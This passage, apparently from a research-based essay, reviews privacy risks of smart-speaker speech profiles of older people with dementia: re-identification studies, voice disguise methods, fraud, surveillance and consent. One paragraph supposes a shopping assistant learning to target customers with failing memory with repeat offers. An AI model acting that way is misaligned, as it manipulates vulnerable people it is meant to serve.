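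The attacker in a care home would also know that the speaker is probably on his list. Wiepert and colleagues tested a similar case, where every unnamed speaker was also among the named ones. Even at 6 million comparisons, they found only 0.008 false matches for every true one, so more than 99% of matches were right. Residents of one home may be harder to tell apart than celebrities, since they are close in age and often grew up in the same area. But even with many times more false matches for every true one, most matches would still be right.

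Anything else an attacker knows narrows the search further. If he compares men's voices only with other men's, he makes about a quarter as many comparisons. If a participant mentions on Facebook that she took part in a study, he can compare only her voice with the study's recordings.

Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *CANDOR*, reran the Mayo Clinic method on three people with dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by nervous system damage), each the only participant in a separate collection of recordings. When the method compared each person with about 2,300 speakers, between 2% and 14% of the matches it accepted were correct for two of the participants, and 82% were correct for the third. Muller and colleagues cannot say whether that person's voice or the recording equipment explained the higher figure. With only one candidate, the share of correct matches approached 100%, as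 expected when there is nobody else to confuse with the speaker. They withheld the country, institution and dates of these collections because together those details would identify the participant to anyone with the institution's patient list.

### Several recordings of the same person

Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) examine how much a second, third and fifth recording add to the risk of re-identifying a speaker in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*. They studied 4,949 volunteers who had read sentences aloud for Common Voice, a public speech collection, and searched for each of them among up to 22,024 candidates.

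Dufour and colleagues disguised all the unnamed speech using two voice-changing systems. They gave every sentence a different borrowed voice so that a matcher could not learn to recognise one disguise. They then tested the disguises against three matching networks, each trained on speech altered by the system it was tested against. This represents an attacker who knows which software was used but not which borrowed voice each sentence was given.

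Most speakers had a linkability close to 0 with one sentence, and most had a linkability of 1 with five. A linkability of 1 means that the system picked the right person in all 55 attempts, with between 21 and 22,024 candidates.

The attack used very little speech. The sentences averaged about five seconds, so five of them come to 25 seconds, and the attacker had less than a minute of named speech per candidate. Ruth gives her speaker 47 three-second commands a week, so she would produce 25 seconds of speech in little more than a day. Her commands are shorter and more repetitive than the test sentences, and she calls them across a kitchen, so an attacker would probably need more of them. After 18 months, the attacker would have about three hours of her speech.

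Extra recordings help an attacker because any one embedding also reflects the particular sentence, the microphone and the borrowed voice. Combining several embeddings averages out much of this variation and leaves what the recordings share. The attacker has to know that the recordings come from the same person, which would be difficult with unlabelled files, but in a speech profile the recordings are already grouped by account.

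More speech does not always make a speaker easier to identify, though. Wiepert and colleagues also tested recordings from 941 Mayo Clinic patients, who had repeated sentences, read a passage, held a long "aaaah" and repeated syllables such as "puh-tuh-kuh". When they matched sentences to sentences, about two-thirds of the accepted matches were right. When they pooled each person's recordings from all the tasks, the figure fell to 36%. The long vowels were probably to blame, since matching them to sentences gave 98.5 false matches for every true one, compared with 0.39 when matching vowels to other vowels.

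A speaker is easier to identify when the recordings being compared contain the same kind of speech. Ruth's commands from this winter closely resemble her commands from last winter. They are less like a wedding toast she gave, so an attacker whose only named recording of her is the toast would have a harder time identifying her.

Dufour and colleagues also looked for people whose voices are always easy or always hard to link. They tried 18 combinations of disguise, matcher and number of sentences, and listed the speakers who were easiest and hardest to link in each. Only five people were among the easiest every time and 166 among the hardest, but 87% were among the easiest at least once. Some of this variation comes from the method, because each list ranks people against others in the same test, and a person can rank among the hardest to link even when nearly everyone is linked. Still, a company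 could not test one matcher on its customers and promise that those it failed to link are safe.

### Illness, ageing and recognisability

In *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2023) found that slurred or hoarse speech is no harder to match to its speaker. Using German recordings from more than 3,800 people, they reached an average equal error rate (EER) of 0.89% on patients with speech and voice disorders, which is lower than the usual figures for standard collections of healthy speech. The error rate was no higher for speech that was harder to understand.

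Their evidence that some disorders make people *more* recognisable is weaker. In groups of 85 adults, the EER was 2.9% for people with dysarthria and 3.1% for healthy people, which is no real difference. It was 2.4% for people with dysphonia, a disorder of the vocal cords that makes the voice hoarse or strained. That gap was statistically significant, but the group with dysphonia used a different headset and was 35 years older on average than the healthy group. Each test also involved only 17 speakers.

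People with Parkinson's disease are about as easy to match by voice as healthy speakers. *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) reported equal error rates (EERs) of 0% to 1.6% for patients and 0.9% to 1.8% for healthy speakers in two sets of Spanish recordings.

Woszczyk, Aloufi and Demetriou note in *Prosody-driven privacy-preserving dementia detection* that speaker embeddings, the sets of numbers used to recognise a voice, are also useful for detecting dementia. They try to separate the rhythm and melody of speech from the identifying information. If a company deletes Ruth's recordings but keeps her voiceprint so that her smart speaker still recognises her, it may therefore still hold information about her health.

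Much less is known about matching across years. Wiepert and colleagues expect that a recording made before a progressive disease changed someone's speech would be harder to match to one made afterwards, but they did not measure this. Healthy ageing changes the voice too. It is reasonable to guess that a recording of Ruth at 78 would match one of her at 79 better than one of her at 88 with dementia.

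Gradual change in a speaker's voice gives her little protection if her recordings stay linked to one account. An attacker with a recent voicemail only has to match it to her recent recordings, and can then use the account to find the earlier ones. Gradual change mainly protects old recordings that someone has separated from the rest.

### Four ways to disguise a voice

Speaker anonymisation means altering recorded speech to make it harder to match to the speaker, while keeping the information needed for a stated use. ("Anonymous" has a stricter meaning in data protection law.) The usual methods differ in how much of the original sound they keep.

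Pitch shifting raises or lowers the whole voice by a fixed amount. Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, raised men's voices by three semitones (about 19% in frequency) and lowered women's by three (about 16%). This preserved the rise and fall of the speech fairly well, and the EER was generally above 40%, but speech recognition made more mistakes on the shifted recordings. An attacker who suspects a pitch shift can also try to reverse it.

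Pitch shifting also leaves a lot of other personal information intact. *CUSCO* describes a recording system for assisted living that stores only pitch-shifted speech. Emotion-recognition software scored 80% on the original speech and 76% on the shifted speech, averaged across the emotions. Pitch shifting would therefore make a resident somewhat harder to identify but would do little to hide her emotions.

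Formant shifting changes the resonances that give a voice much of its character, so the speaker sounds as if they had a differently shaped throat and mouth. Cui and colleagues compared two kinds of formant shifting with pitch shifting. Overall, the simpler kind of formant shifting preserved words and emotion best of the three but protected identity least.

*The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits* (Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2024) reported better results on more than 2,700 German speakers. Anonymisation raised the EER by as much as 1,933%, or about twentyfold, and software could still detect most of the disorders about as well as before. But the starting EERs were low, so a twentyfold rise can still leave the figure well below 50%. The matcher had also been trained on ordinary speech, and Franzreb and colleagues warn that such tests overestimate privacy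 because a real attacker can train a matcher on disguised recordings.

Formant shifting is easy to hear. In Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025), *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*, ten listeners who heard the original and altered versions side by side picked out the altered one 91% of the time. They rated the sound quality of the originals at 79 out of 100 and the altered versions at 49. A senior voice doctor nevertheless gave nearly the same severity ratings to both versions for three of the disorders, and never changed a rating by more than one grade. The alteration was hardest to hear in recordings of people with dysphonia, yet their speech had the strongest protection by EER, so how altered a recording sounded did not show how well it hid the speaker.

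Voice conversion replaces the speaker's voice with someone else's but keeps the timing. The version Franzreb and colleagues tested cuts the speech into very short slices, replaces each one with the average of the four most similar slices from another person's recordings, and builds new audio from the results. Pauses remain almost unchanged. Intonation becomes smoother, and vocal tremor and breathiness largely disappear because the healthy person who supplied the slices did not have them.

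Transcription and resynthesis disguises a voice most thoroughly. Software transcribes the words, and a synthetic voice reads them out. This removes all of the original sound, including the speed, pauses and trembling, and the transcription software usually leaves out stutters and hesitations too. If a woman took nine seconds to ask what day it is, the synthetic voice would ask it at a normal pace.

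### Hiding the speaker without hiding the illness

Franzreb and colleagues measured this trade-off for Parkinson's disease. They trained a separate matcher and a separate disease detector for each kind of disguised speech. The table gives the range across two data sets and two speaking tasks.

| Speech | EER for patients | F1 for detecting Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0–1.6% | 0.79–0.86 |
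| Voice conversion | 10–25% | 0.74–0.82 |
| Transcription and resynthesis | 30–59% | 0.49–0.64 |

Voice conversion lowered the detector's F1 by only 3 to 7 points, but a matcher with an equal error rate (EER) of 10% still identifies speakers very well. Resynthesis hid speakers' identities much better but ruined the detector's performance. Voice conversion also protected people less when they talked freely for half a minute than when they spoke single sentences, which is a concern for anyone who chats to a companion robot. A detector trained on ordinary speech did poorly on converted speech, so researchers who receive disguised recordings would have to train their own.

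Cui and colleagues reported EERs of 43% to 51% for voice conversion, which would be close to perfect protection. They used different conversion software, but much of the gap probably arises because the attacker in their main test was a ready-made matcher that had not been trained on disguised speech.

Their answer to the trade-off is to choose a different disguise for each medical purpose. Their system, CASA, uses a large language model to read a description of the task, pick a method, test the result and try again if it fails, up to seven times. They evaluated it on 14 tasks in five languages, including three that involve Alzheimer's disease. A task counted as a success if it met these conditions:

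- The EER was at least 20%.
- Software that located private details in the words reached an F1 of at least 0.75, where the recordings contained such details.
- Accuracy at classifying the illness, averaged over the groups, fell by less than three percentage points.

CASA succeeded on all 14 tasks, and the best single method succeeded on 8. SecureSpeech, an existing system that disguises the voice and replaces private details, succeeded on 4.

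The comparison somewhat overstates CASA's advantage. Two of the tasks required removing private details, which none of the single methods can do, so each could have passed at most 12 tasks. CASA could also retry until its scores met the conditions, while each fixed method had one attempt. A researcher could do much the same by hand, trying every method and keeping whichever worked, and this is still useful advice because the right method varied. Resynthesis reduced the detection of voice disorders almost to guessing. Disguise generally did less harm in cognitive and mental health tasks, perhaps because the signs of those conditions lie more in words and pauses. Even in those tasks, the effect depended on the recording. Resynthesis did significant damage when Spanish speakers all read the same two sentences of *Don Quixote*, since they differed only in delivery.

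The 20% threshold is the bigger problem, because at that level the matcher is still right about four times in five when it compares two recordings. Dufour and colleagues' results suggest that it would do better with more recordings. Cui and colleagues did test CASA against outside attackers. One, trained only on speech disguised by resynthesis, had an average EER of 34%, but CASA sometimes used other disguises. A second attacker, a language model that compared pairs of audio clips, was wrong 44% of the time.

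Clinicians rated the disguised recordings above 4 out of 5 for acceptability when asked about sharing them with outside researchers under a data-use agreement. CASA looks good enough for that purpose, but the ratings don't support putting the files on a public website.

Work aimed specifically at cognitive decline is less convincing. In *Obfuscation via pitch-shifting for balancing privacy and diagnostic utility*, Ahangaran, Dawalatabad and colleagues (2025) tested pitch shifts of up to five semitones, along with added noise and changes of speed, on 128 recordings from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health study, and 85 from DementiaBank Delaware. On disguised Framingham speech, their software sorted people into healthy, MCI and dementia groups with 62.2% accuracy at an EER of 33%. On disguised Delaware speech, it distinguished healthy people from those with MCI with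 63.7% accuracy at an EER of 18%.

Those accuracies are hardly better than giving the same answer every time. In the Framingham set, 78 of the 128 recordings came from people with dementia, so always guessing "dementia" would be right 61% of the time. In the Delaware set, always guessing "MCI" would be right 60% of the time. The software was right about 70% of the time on unaltered Framingham speech, so the disguise removed most of its advantage over guessing.

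Ahangaran and colleagues, at Boston University and partner institutions, combine privacy and accuracy into one score: α × EER + (1 − α) × accuracy, where α is the weight given to privacy. With equal weights, the Framingham result scores 0.48, but so would a system with 90% accuracy and an EER of 6%, which would leave almost everyone recognisable. It is therefore safer to compare disguises on the two figures separately.

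Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam (2026), in *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation*, report what looks like a much better result. They add a disturbance to the audio around important words so that speech recognition fails, then train a second network to remove the speaker's identity from the embeddings. On 552 picture descriptions, the F1 score for dementia detection fell only from 0.83 to 0.79, and the EER after the disguise was 54%.

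However, the EER for the unaltered recordings was already 53%. The matcher did no better than chance on undisguised voices, so its failure on disguised ones is not evidence that the disguise works. People with dementia are unlikely to be naturally unrecognisable, given that other teams matched patients with Parkinson's disease and speech disorders with errors below 2%. A fault in the matching set-up is a better explanation. The paper also gives the final EER as 59% in one place and 49.8% in another. A different measure of how well software could name the speaker fell only from 0.30 to 0.22 in the comparison that included unaltered speech.

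It is also doubtful whether the disguise hides what was said. The speech recogniser Whisper got every word of the disguised speech wrong, and Kenne and colleagues count this as protection against a human eavesdropper. But on a standard measure of intelligibility, where 1 is best, the disguised speech scored 0.76 for people with dementia and 0.84 for healthy people, so a person might well understand it.

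### What the words give away

Even a perfect disguise of the voice leaves the words unchanged. Some of them identify the speaker directly, such as a name, a street or a telephone number, and software can look for and mask these. CASA gives the transcript to a language model that runs on the researchers' own computers, so that no outside company receives it. The model marks the private details, and the system covers the matching stretches of audio with noise. If the system resynthesises the speech, it first removes the details from the text.

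On calls to a Chinese psychological support line, CASA reached an F1 of 0.86 at finding private details, compared with 0.57 for the standard name-finding software in SecureSpeech. If misses and false alarms were equally common, CASA would have missed about one detail in seven. The calls lasted nearly 40 minutes on average, and one missed surname could be enough to identify the caller. Clinicians rated the masking lower on these calls than on short, scripted recordings, and Cui and colleagues suggest this is because long conversations depend so much on context. A sentence such as "My husband had the bakery opposite the station" contains no name, address or number, but many people in the town could identify the speaker from it.

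People can also be identified by how they phrase things. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, showed this using Fisher, a collection of nearly 2,000 hours of American telephone conversations. They transcribed the calls and had a synthetic voice read the transcripts aloud, which defeated a voice matcher. They then transcribed the synthetic speech and gave the text to a program originally designed to work out who had written Reddit posts. It could still link speakers, and it did better with more utterances.

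The program could not have used the topic of conversation, because two calls from the same person were always about different topics and two calls from different people were always about the same one. That left style, such as favourite words, sentence structure and the length of each remark. Masking names would remove almost none of this.

The order of speech sounds alone can be distinctive. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) tested audiobook recordings that had been transcribed and resynthesised by software, using only the order of the sounds and not their lengths. A matcher still achieved an EER of 32%. Much of this accuracy came from the books, because each volunteer reads particular ones with their own vocabulary and characters. Everyday speech is less distinctive, and a request such as "set a timer for ten minutes" would give an attacker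 almost no clue to who is speaking.

The best defence Aggazzotti and colleagues found is to have a language model paraphrase the conversation before the synthetic voice reads it. With every model they tried, the style-matching program performed at around chance. Rewriting about 16 utterances at once worked better than rewriting them one by one, because a person's style also shows in how their remarks follow each other. A small model that runs locally did nearly as well as GPT-5 and avoids sending private conversations to another company. However, the style-matching program had not been trained on paraphrased speech, so a better-prepared attacker might beat chance.

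Paraphrasing would destroy much of the evidence that dementia researchers look for. If Ruth says "turn off the, the thing, that thing in the hall", a good paraphrase is "turn off the hall light", which removes the repetition and hesitation and fills in the missing word. A company that only wants to know which commands its customers use would lose nothing it needs.

Paraphrasing also leaves the facts in place, because it is meant to preserve meaning. Suppose Ruth asks for the same church service every Sunday, rings her sister at six and sets a reminder for her eye drops at nine. A carer or neighbour who read a month of those requests could probably still tell they were hers, even with her voice replaced, her sister's name masked and every sentence rewritten.

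## Who can reach a profile and what harm can follow

The people most likely to read a month of Ruth's requests already know the requests are hers. Her daughter can open them in the Alexa app, and if Ruth used a monitored home-care service, its staff might also see clips and transcripts. Contractors, advertisers and thieves are less interested in Ruth herself, but some of them can reach thousands of profiles at once.

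### Relatives and care staff

The account holder, in Ruth's case her daughter, usually sees the most. Home-care monitoring gives some relatives a similar view from much further away, such as the writer Steven Blum, who uses Sensi.AI's listening devices to monitor his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes Blum's list of what the system records, which includes coughs, toilet flushes and "even snippets of private conversations". This list is hard to reconcile with the founder's statement that Sensi.AI does not process or store the content of personal conversations.

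Older people may also tell a machine things they keep from their families. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) cites research in which older adults saw AI assistants as a way to get help with drug use, sex, isolation and dementia, subjects they might not want to raise with a relative or doctor. A relative who owns the account can read the questions. In another study it cites, older people wanted an assistant to work for them for as long as possible and to share more with others only if their health declined. But Ruth's daughter has had full access to Ruth's speaker since the first day, when Ruth was well.

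Relatives with legal authority to decide for a patient may also have a legitimate claim to see some of the monitoring data. Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, accept this but warn that curiosity may lead relatives to look at things the patient would rather keep private. The patient may not know what the sensors collect or who can see it.

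Care staff can see whatever their employer's system passes on, such as the alerts, clips and transcripts that Sensi.AI offers to agencies. They can also make recordings themselves. In August 2026 the health technology company PointClickCare announced software within its electronic health record system that records care conversations through a staff member's phone. If a resident mentions her son's divorce while a nurse changes her dressing, the software could record that along with the state of the wound.

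### The provider and other companies

A provider's employees and contractors can hear the recordings the company selects for checking. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon used thousands of people around the world, some of them contractors, to listen to and transcribe Alexa recordings. These workers saw the customer's first name and account number, but not their full name or address.

Providers can also release recordings by mistake. In 2018 a German customer who had asked Amazon for his own data received about 1,700 recordings of a stranger. Journalists at the magazine *c't* identified the stranger from details in his requests, including first names and questions about the weather, without needing voice-matching software.

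A third-party app on a smart speaker normally receives only what the user says to that app, not the user's whole history. But in 2019 the German company Security Research Labs built Alexa apps that passed Amazon's checks and then kept listening after users thought they had closed them. The company built the apps to demonstrate this weakness, and they are not evidence that anyone has used it to steal data.

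Advertisers can pay to reach a category of people, so they rarely need to hear anyone's speech. In *Your Echos are Heard* (2022), Umar Iqbal and colleagues created test accounts, gave them different interests by talking to an Echo, and measured how much advertisers then bid to reach them. Some bids were up to 30 times higher than those for accounts that had not used the speaker. Wellness apps can also sell users' information to data brokers, according to an article reviewed in *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026).

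Anyone who buys a company may get its whole archive. In 2025 Amazon bought Bee, a start-up whose wristband listens to its wearer's conversations and turns them into summaries and reminders. People who had trusted Bee with their conversations became customers of a much larger company that is also a retailer.

### Courts, police and thieves

Courts and police can demand recordings that a provider still holds. Police in Arkansas obtained a warrant for recordings from a murder suspect's Echo. Amazon resisted, then handed them over in 2017 after the suspect agreed, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. Malo and colleagues also found authors who worried that voice recordings could be used in divorce cases, though they had not seen this happen. For an older person, a fight over a will seems at least as likely. A disinherited son could seek recordings from the month his mother signed it to argue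 that she was already confused, though the same recordings might help show that she understood what she was doing.

Thieves can take any data that a provider fails to protect. In 2019 journalists at *Computer Sweden* found 2.7 million recorded calls to Sweden's health advice line on a server that required no password. Anyone who found the address could listen to callers describing their symptoms to nurses. This weakness was much more basic than those that experts in voice disguise or encryption usually discuss.

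### Fraud and voice cloning

A harm is *documented* if people have suffered it through stored speech or similar monitoring, *plausible* if each step leading to it has happened separately, and *speculative* if there is no known example of an essential step.

Fraud against older people is common. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026). Most victims never report their losses. The FTC estimates the true total at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (*Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*, Inland News Today, 2026). Only 6% of older victims reported losing $100,000 or more, but they accounted for 70% of the reported losses, so the estimate depends heavily on how many large losses go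 unreported.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's own Internet Crime Complaint Center, and is more useful on AI.

| Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All complaints from people aged 60 and over | $7.75 billion |
| Complaints from this group that mentioned AI | $352 million |
| Personal data breaches reported by this group | $324 million |
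| "Distress" scams, all ages | just over $5 million |

In a distress scam, the victim hears what sounds like a relative in trouble, and the fraudster may have cloned the relative's voice. The $5 million is a tiny fraction of the total. It is surely too low, since victims may not realise that a voice was artificial, but the true figure would have to be hundreds of times higher to match investment fraud, which cost people over 60 about $3.5 billion. The FBI only began recording whether older people's complaints involved AI in 2025, so there is no trend to report yet.

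Speech profiles could plausibly contribute to such frauds, but these statistics do not record where a fraudster got a voice. A thief who can clone one from a voicemail greeting has little reason to break into Amazon's systems. A distress scam against Ruth would require her grandson's voice, not hers. Her own recordings would be useful for impersonating her to her daughter, or to a bank that recognises customers by voice.

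The transcripts may well be more dangerous than the audio. Someone who read them would know that Ruth calls her sister at six, takes eye drops at nine and sometimes asks the date four times in a morning. They could then phone her and pose as her pharmacist without cloning a voice. Impersonation is the most frequently reported fraud in the United States, with more than a million reports in 2025, according to FTC testimony to Congress.

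Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* describes a kinder use of cloned voices. A.I.ways Call imitates relatives to comfort people with dementia and relieve their carers, but it has raised safety concerns. One worry is that a woman who regularly enjoys calls from an artificial version of her son would have no reason to distrust a fraudulent call in his voice.

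### Selling to people whose judgment is failing

Companies have sold lists of vulnerable older people to criminals. In 2021 the American marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a criminal charge that it had sold data on millions of consumers to mail fraudsters. Many of the fraudsters' victims were elderly. Epsilon's employees had used statistical models to find the people most likely to respond to the mailings.

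Doing the same with speech is plausible, even without an accurate detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 31% of flagged users had mild cognitive impairment, about three times the share among all users. A mailing list of those flagged users would be useful to a seller, who would lose only a little money on each healthy person who ignored the offer. A doctor who made the same number of mistakes would lose her patients' trust.

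A shopping assistant can exploit people with dementia without anyone trying to identify them. Suppose it learns which customers tend to accept a second offer, or an offer they have already accepted that morning. It might then concentrate on people with poor memories, even though no engineer intended this and no database records dementia. This manipulation would be hard to prove, because the company could truthfully say it had never inferred anybody's health. The company could also use the same pattern to protect people, for example by asking a customer whether she really wants a third kettle this week.

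### Insurance and credit

The risk that insurers will use speech profiles is speculative. Saunders and colleagues know of no precedent for an insurance company obtaining speech data. They consider it unclear how much people would have to disclose about what their speech had revealed, or whether insurers could make sense of it.

An insurer could learn Ruth's decline score without the recordings. If a doctor copies the score into her medical record, it could reach the insurer through an ordinary application for long-term care cover that asks about memory problems. Ruth would then have to explain a score that is wrong for most of the people it flags. Some people may avoid testing for this reason. Saunders and colleagues cite research in which people feared stigma and discrimination if they shared the results of other Alzheimer's tests.

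The use of speech profiles in credit decisions is even more speculative. Lenders have a motive, since Lauren Nicholas and colleagues found in 2020 that Americans with dementia had begun missing payments up to six years before their diagnosis. But a lender would gain little from Ruth's requests for the radio, because it would already see any missed payments in her payment history.

### Who learns of a diagnosis first

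A speech profile can show other people signs of decline before the patient has heard a diagnosis from a doctor and decided whom to tell. Sensi.AI alerts the home-care agency when a client seems confused about medication, so a manager may suspect a problem before the client or her doctor does. Ruth's daughter could come to suspect the same thing by listening to a week of recordings. Families and agencies plausibly learn of decline this way already, but nobody has counted how often.

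This loss is difficult to repair because Ruth can't make her daughter forget what she heard. If the daughter tells her brother and he tells his wife, Ruth may be the last person in the family to learn that everyone is discussing her memory. Some people would be glad not to have to break the news, but others would want to tell their family themselves or wait until after an event such as a wedding.

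### Surveillance and self-censorship

Families and care homes already monitor older people, and this harm is documented, mostly for cameras and movement sensors. By late 2025, eighteen US states had passed laws allowing families to put cameras in care homes, according to the University of Washington School of Social Work's *From Cameras to Chatbots* (2025). Clara Berridge, a gerontologist at the school, worries about residents' dignity and about preemptively treating staff as suspects. Cameras also help only residents who have someone to watch the footage.

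Relatives can misread monitoring data. KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera* describes a woman whose app seemed to show that her father was active around the house. She later realised that the sensors had been tracking his dog. A microphone might similarly pick up a television instead of the person.

There is a serious case for monitoring. Lahr and colleagues argue that sensors can increase patients' freedom when they replace physical restraint, and they cite preliminary results suggesting that falls might drop by half. Some patients accept the intrusion because it takes a burden off their families, but a friend of Blum's, discussing his father, told him, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." Lahr and colleagues go too far in concluding that sensors raise no issue of harm in clinical practice because staff presumably won't use the information harmfully.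 They also acknowledge that staff may spend less time with patients if alarms determine when they visit. Their presumption doesn't extend to private homes, where nobody supervises the relatives who see the information.

In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge and Zhou surveyed 825 Americans about ways to control remote monitoring devices. They note that people with memory problems are frequent targets for this monitoring, but that it is unknown how their preferences differ from other people's.

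Self-censorship is documented for monitoring in general. KFF Health News reports that some people changed their habits in response to monitoring technology. Microphones plausibly have the same effect on talk, and may inhibit people more in some ways. For example, a resident who wants to complain about a carer needs a place to do so where the carer's employer isn't listening. In Taiwan, Saunders and colleagues found that online scams and security fears had made people wary of joining trials and using new technology, so people can lose out before any recording begins. People who stop asking their smart speaker about dementia also lose one of the few places where they felt able to ask.

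### After the subject dies

If Ruth dies and nobody else uses her speaker, automatic deletion would empty her history after 18 months. Without it, some 12,000 recordings could remain in her daughter's account for as long as the account exists. Her daughter might treasure them, and for many families, losing a relative's voice because they forgot about a deletion setting would be worse than keeping too many recordings.

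Companion robots raise the same problem with much longer conversations. Clara Xie, a PhD student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to a robot and its data when the owner dies. "We don't know the answers," she says in Sweatman (2026), *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*. *U of M researchers studying ‘digital legacy planning’* (Macintosh, 2026) describes a University of Manitoba project on how people could plan for their digital belongings. After learning about the project, one woman who already has a traditional will is considering naming a "digital heir" too. An heir would be of limited use to Ruth unless Amazon recognised that the recordings in her daughter's account were Ruth's to leave.

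A speech profile is also ideal material for a "griefbot", a chatbot that imitates a dead person. Some bereaved Canadians have already used griefbots, but most Canadians in a recent survey said they would not use one to cope with losing their partner (Beauchemin, 2026, *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'*). If most of Ruth's recordings date from her last years, a griefbot built from her profile could reproduce her as she spoke with dementia rather than as her family would like to remember her.

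Living people also have an interest in the profile. It contains visitors' voices, and some forms of Alzheimer's disease run in families, so evidence of Ruth's illness may also reveal something about her daughter's risk. The danger that someone will use a dead parent's speech against a child is speculative, but the child has a reason to care how long the profile lasts.

### Whether voice data need their own rules

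Malo and colleagues reviewed 65 articles from 2009 to 2024 on the ethical, legal and social effects of using voice and speech data in healthcare. They conclude that these data need adapted rules but not a wholly separate regime. They call this position contextualism and borrow it from similar debates about genetics and brain research.

The literature behind this conclusion contains little new evidence. Forty-two of the articles were reviews of some kind and, judging by their types, only nine collected data through surveys, interviews or other methods. Eight dealt with Alzheimer's disease and cognitive decline, compared with 30 on mental health. Few covered private companies. The review is therefore a good guide to what scholars worry about, but its shortage of documented harms is very weak evidence of how often companies cause them.

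The argument can still be tested by asking whether any feature of a speech profile is unique.

| Feature of a speech profile | Other data with this feature | How existing rules could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| It can reveal an illness the person never mentioned | Genetic tests, typed messages | Treat a computed decline score as health data |
| It can identify someone after her name is gone | DNA | Stop treating the removal of names as enough |
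| It includes other people | Home cameras | Limit the use of visitors' speech |
| It grows while the person may be losing capacity | Movement sensors | Ask for agreement more than once |

Every feature has a precedent, which supports Malo and colleagues. A law that protected only sound would also leave out people who used Gautam and colleagues' chatbot, which looked for cognitive decline in typed answers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a transcript still counts as voice, and companies could respond by deleting the audio and keeping the text.

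The argument is weaker where there are no suitable rules to adapt. According to one article in the review, private companies running trials with digital samples do not necessarily fall under the US federal rules that protect research participants. A memory clinic already has duties of confidentiality, which a regulator could extend to speech, but a retailer that computes the same score from a kitchen timer may have no such duties, in which case lawmakers would have to create them. The new duties could apply to anyone who infers a person's health from her voice, typing or repeated purchases.

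## Whether the user understands and can decide

Many uses of a speech profile are acceptable if the speaker agrees to them. (Data protection law determines when a company needs consent at all.) A memory clinic does Ruth a service if it analyses her kitchen recordings at her request, but it would wrong her if it got them from her daughter and analysed them in secret. Ruth's agreement counts only if she has been told what she needs to know, has understood it, has the capacity to decide, and has not been pressured. Speech profiles make all four conditions harder to meet.

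### Information, understanding and the freedom to refuse

Nobody can tell Ruth everything that software may one day infer from her voice. For *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), researchers labelled the emotions in recordings from the Pitt Corpus, a collection of dementia speech that dates to at least 1994. The speakers had consented to research, but they could hardly have foreseen this use three decades later. The researchers acknowledge that the speakers cannot review or contest the labels.

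A person can knowingly consent to a range of research uses without hearing about each method in advance. *A longitudinal observational study of home-based conversations for detecting early dementia* (Kumpik, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) describes a University of Bristol project in which people with MCI or early Alzheimer's disease recorded their conversations in front of the television. They agreed that their data could be stored for up to 20 years, by which time a patient of average age would be 91. The team planned to share de-identified data only with researchers whose projects had ethical approval. A company that asks to use recordings "to improve its services" sets much looser limits, so its customers know far less about what they are agreeing to.

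Some people do not understand the risks even after a careful explanation. Before the Bristol project began, its organisers tested their consent process on the public. On average, 86% of people properly understood the risks and 92% agreed to take part, so at least 6 in every 100 agreed without properly understanding. People who buy a smart speaker rarely get an explanation nearly as thorough.

A person's capacity can fade while a device keeps recording, but even someone with full capacity may not feel free to refuse, because the microphone often comes with something she needs. If a home-care agency installs listening devices for all its clients, a woman who objects may have to find another agency. Ruth would have to reject a present from her daughter. A room microphone also works without the person's cooperation. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia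 Care* (2026), a review, notes that people usually take wearing a sensor as a sign of consent. That assumption is already doubtful in dementia, and a sensor on a shelf doesn't provide any such sign.

Well-meaning relatives can apply pressure. Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026), in *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, ran workshops with three older people and six family caregivers. The caregivers gave high priority to voice AI that would persuade older people to accept help. One imagined a video of Harrison Ford saying it was fine to wear an adult diaper. An older participant wanted a "kill switch" for any system that went too far. A companion that could persuade Ruth to take her pills could also persuade her to leave its recording on.

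### The Privacy Cards study

Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) were concerned that voice assistants increasingly reach people who do not know how they work, including nursing-home residents. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, they looked closely at what a few older users understood. They recruited four women and one man aged 62 to 85, all living alone, through senior centres in New York City. Each participant used an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, for at least five weeks before the privacy interview. According to their logs, they typically used it between 36 and 71 times a week, about as much as Ruth uses hers.

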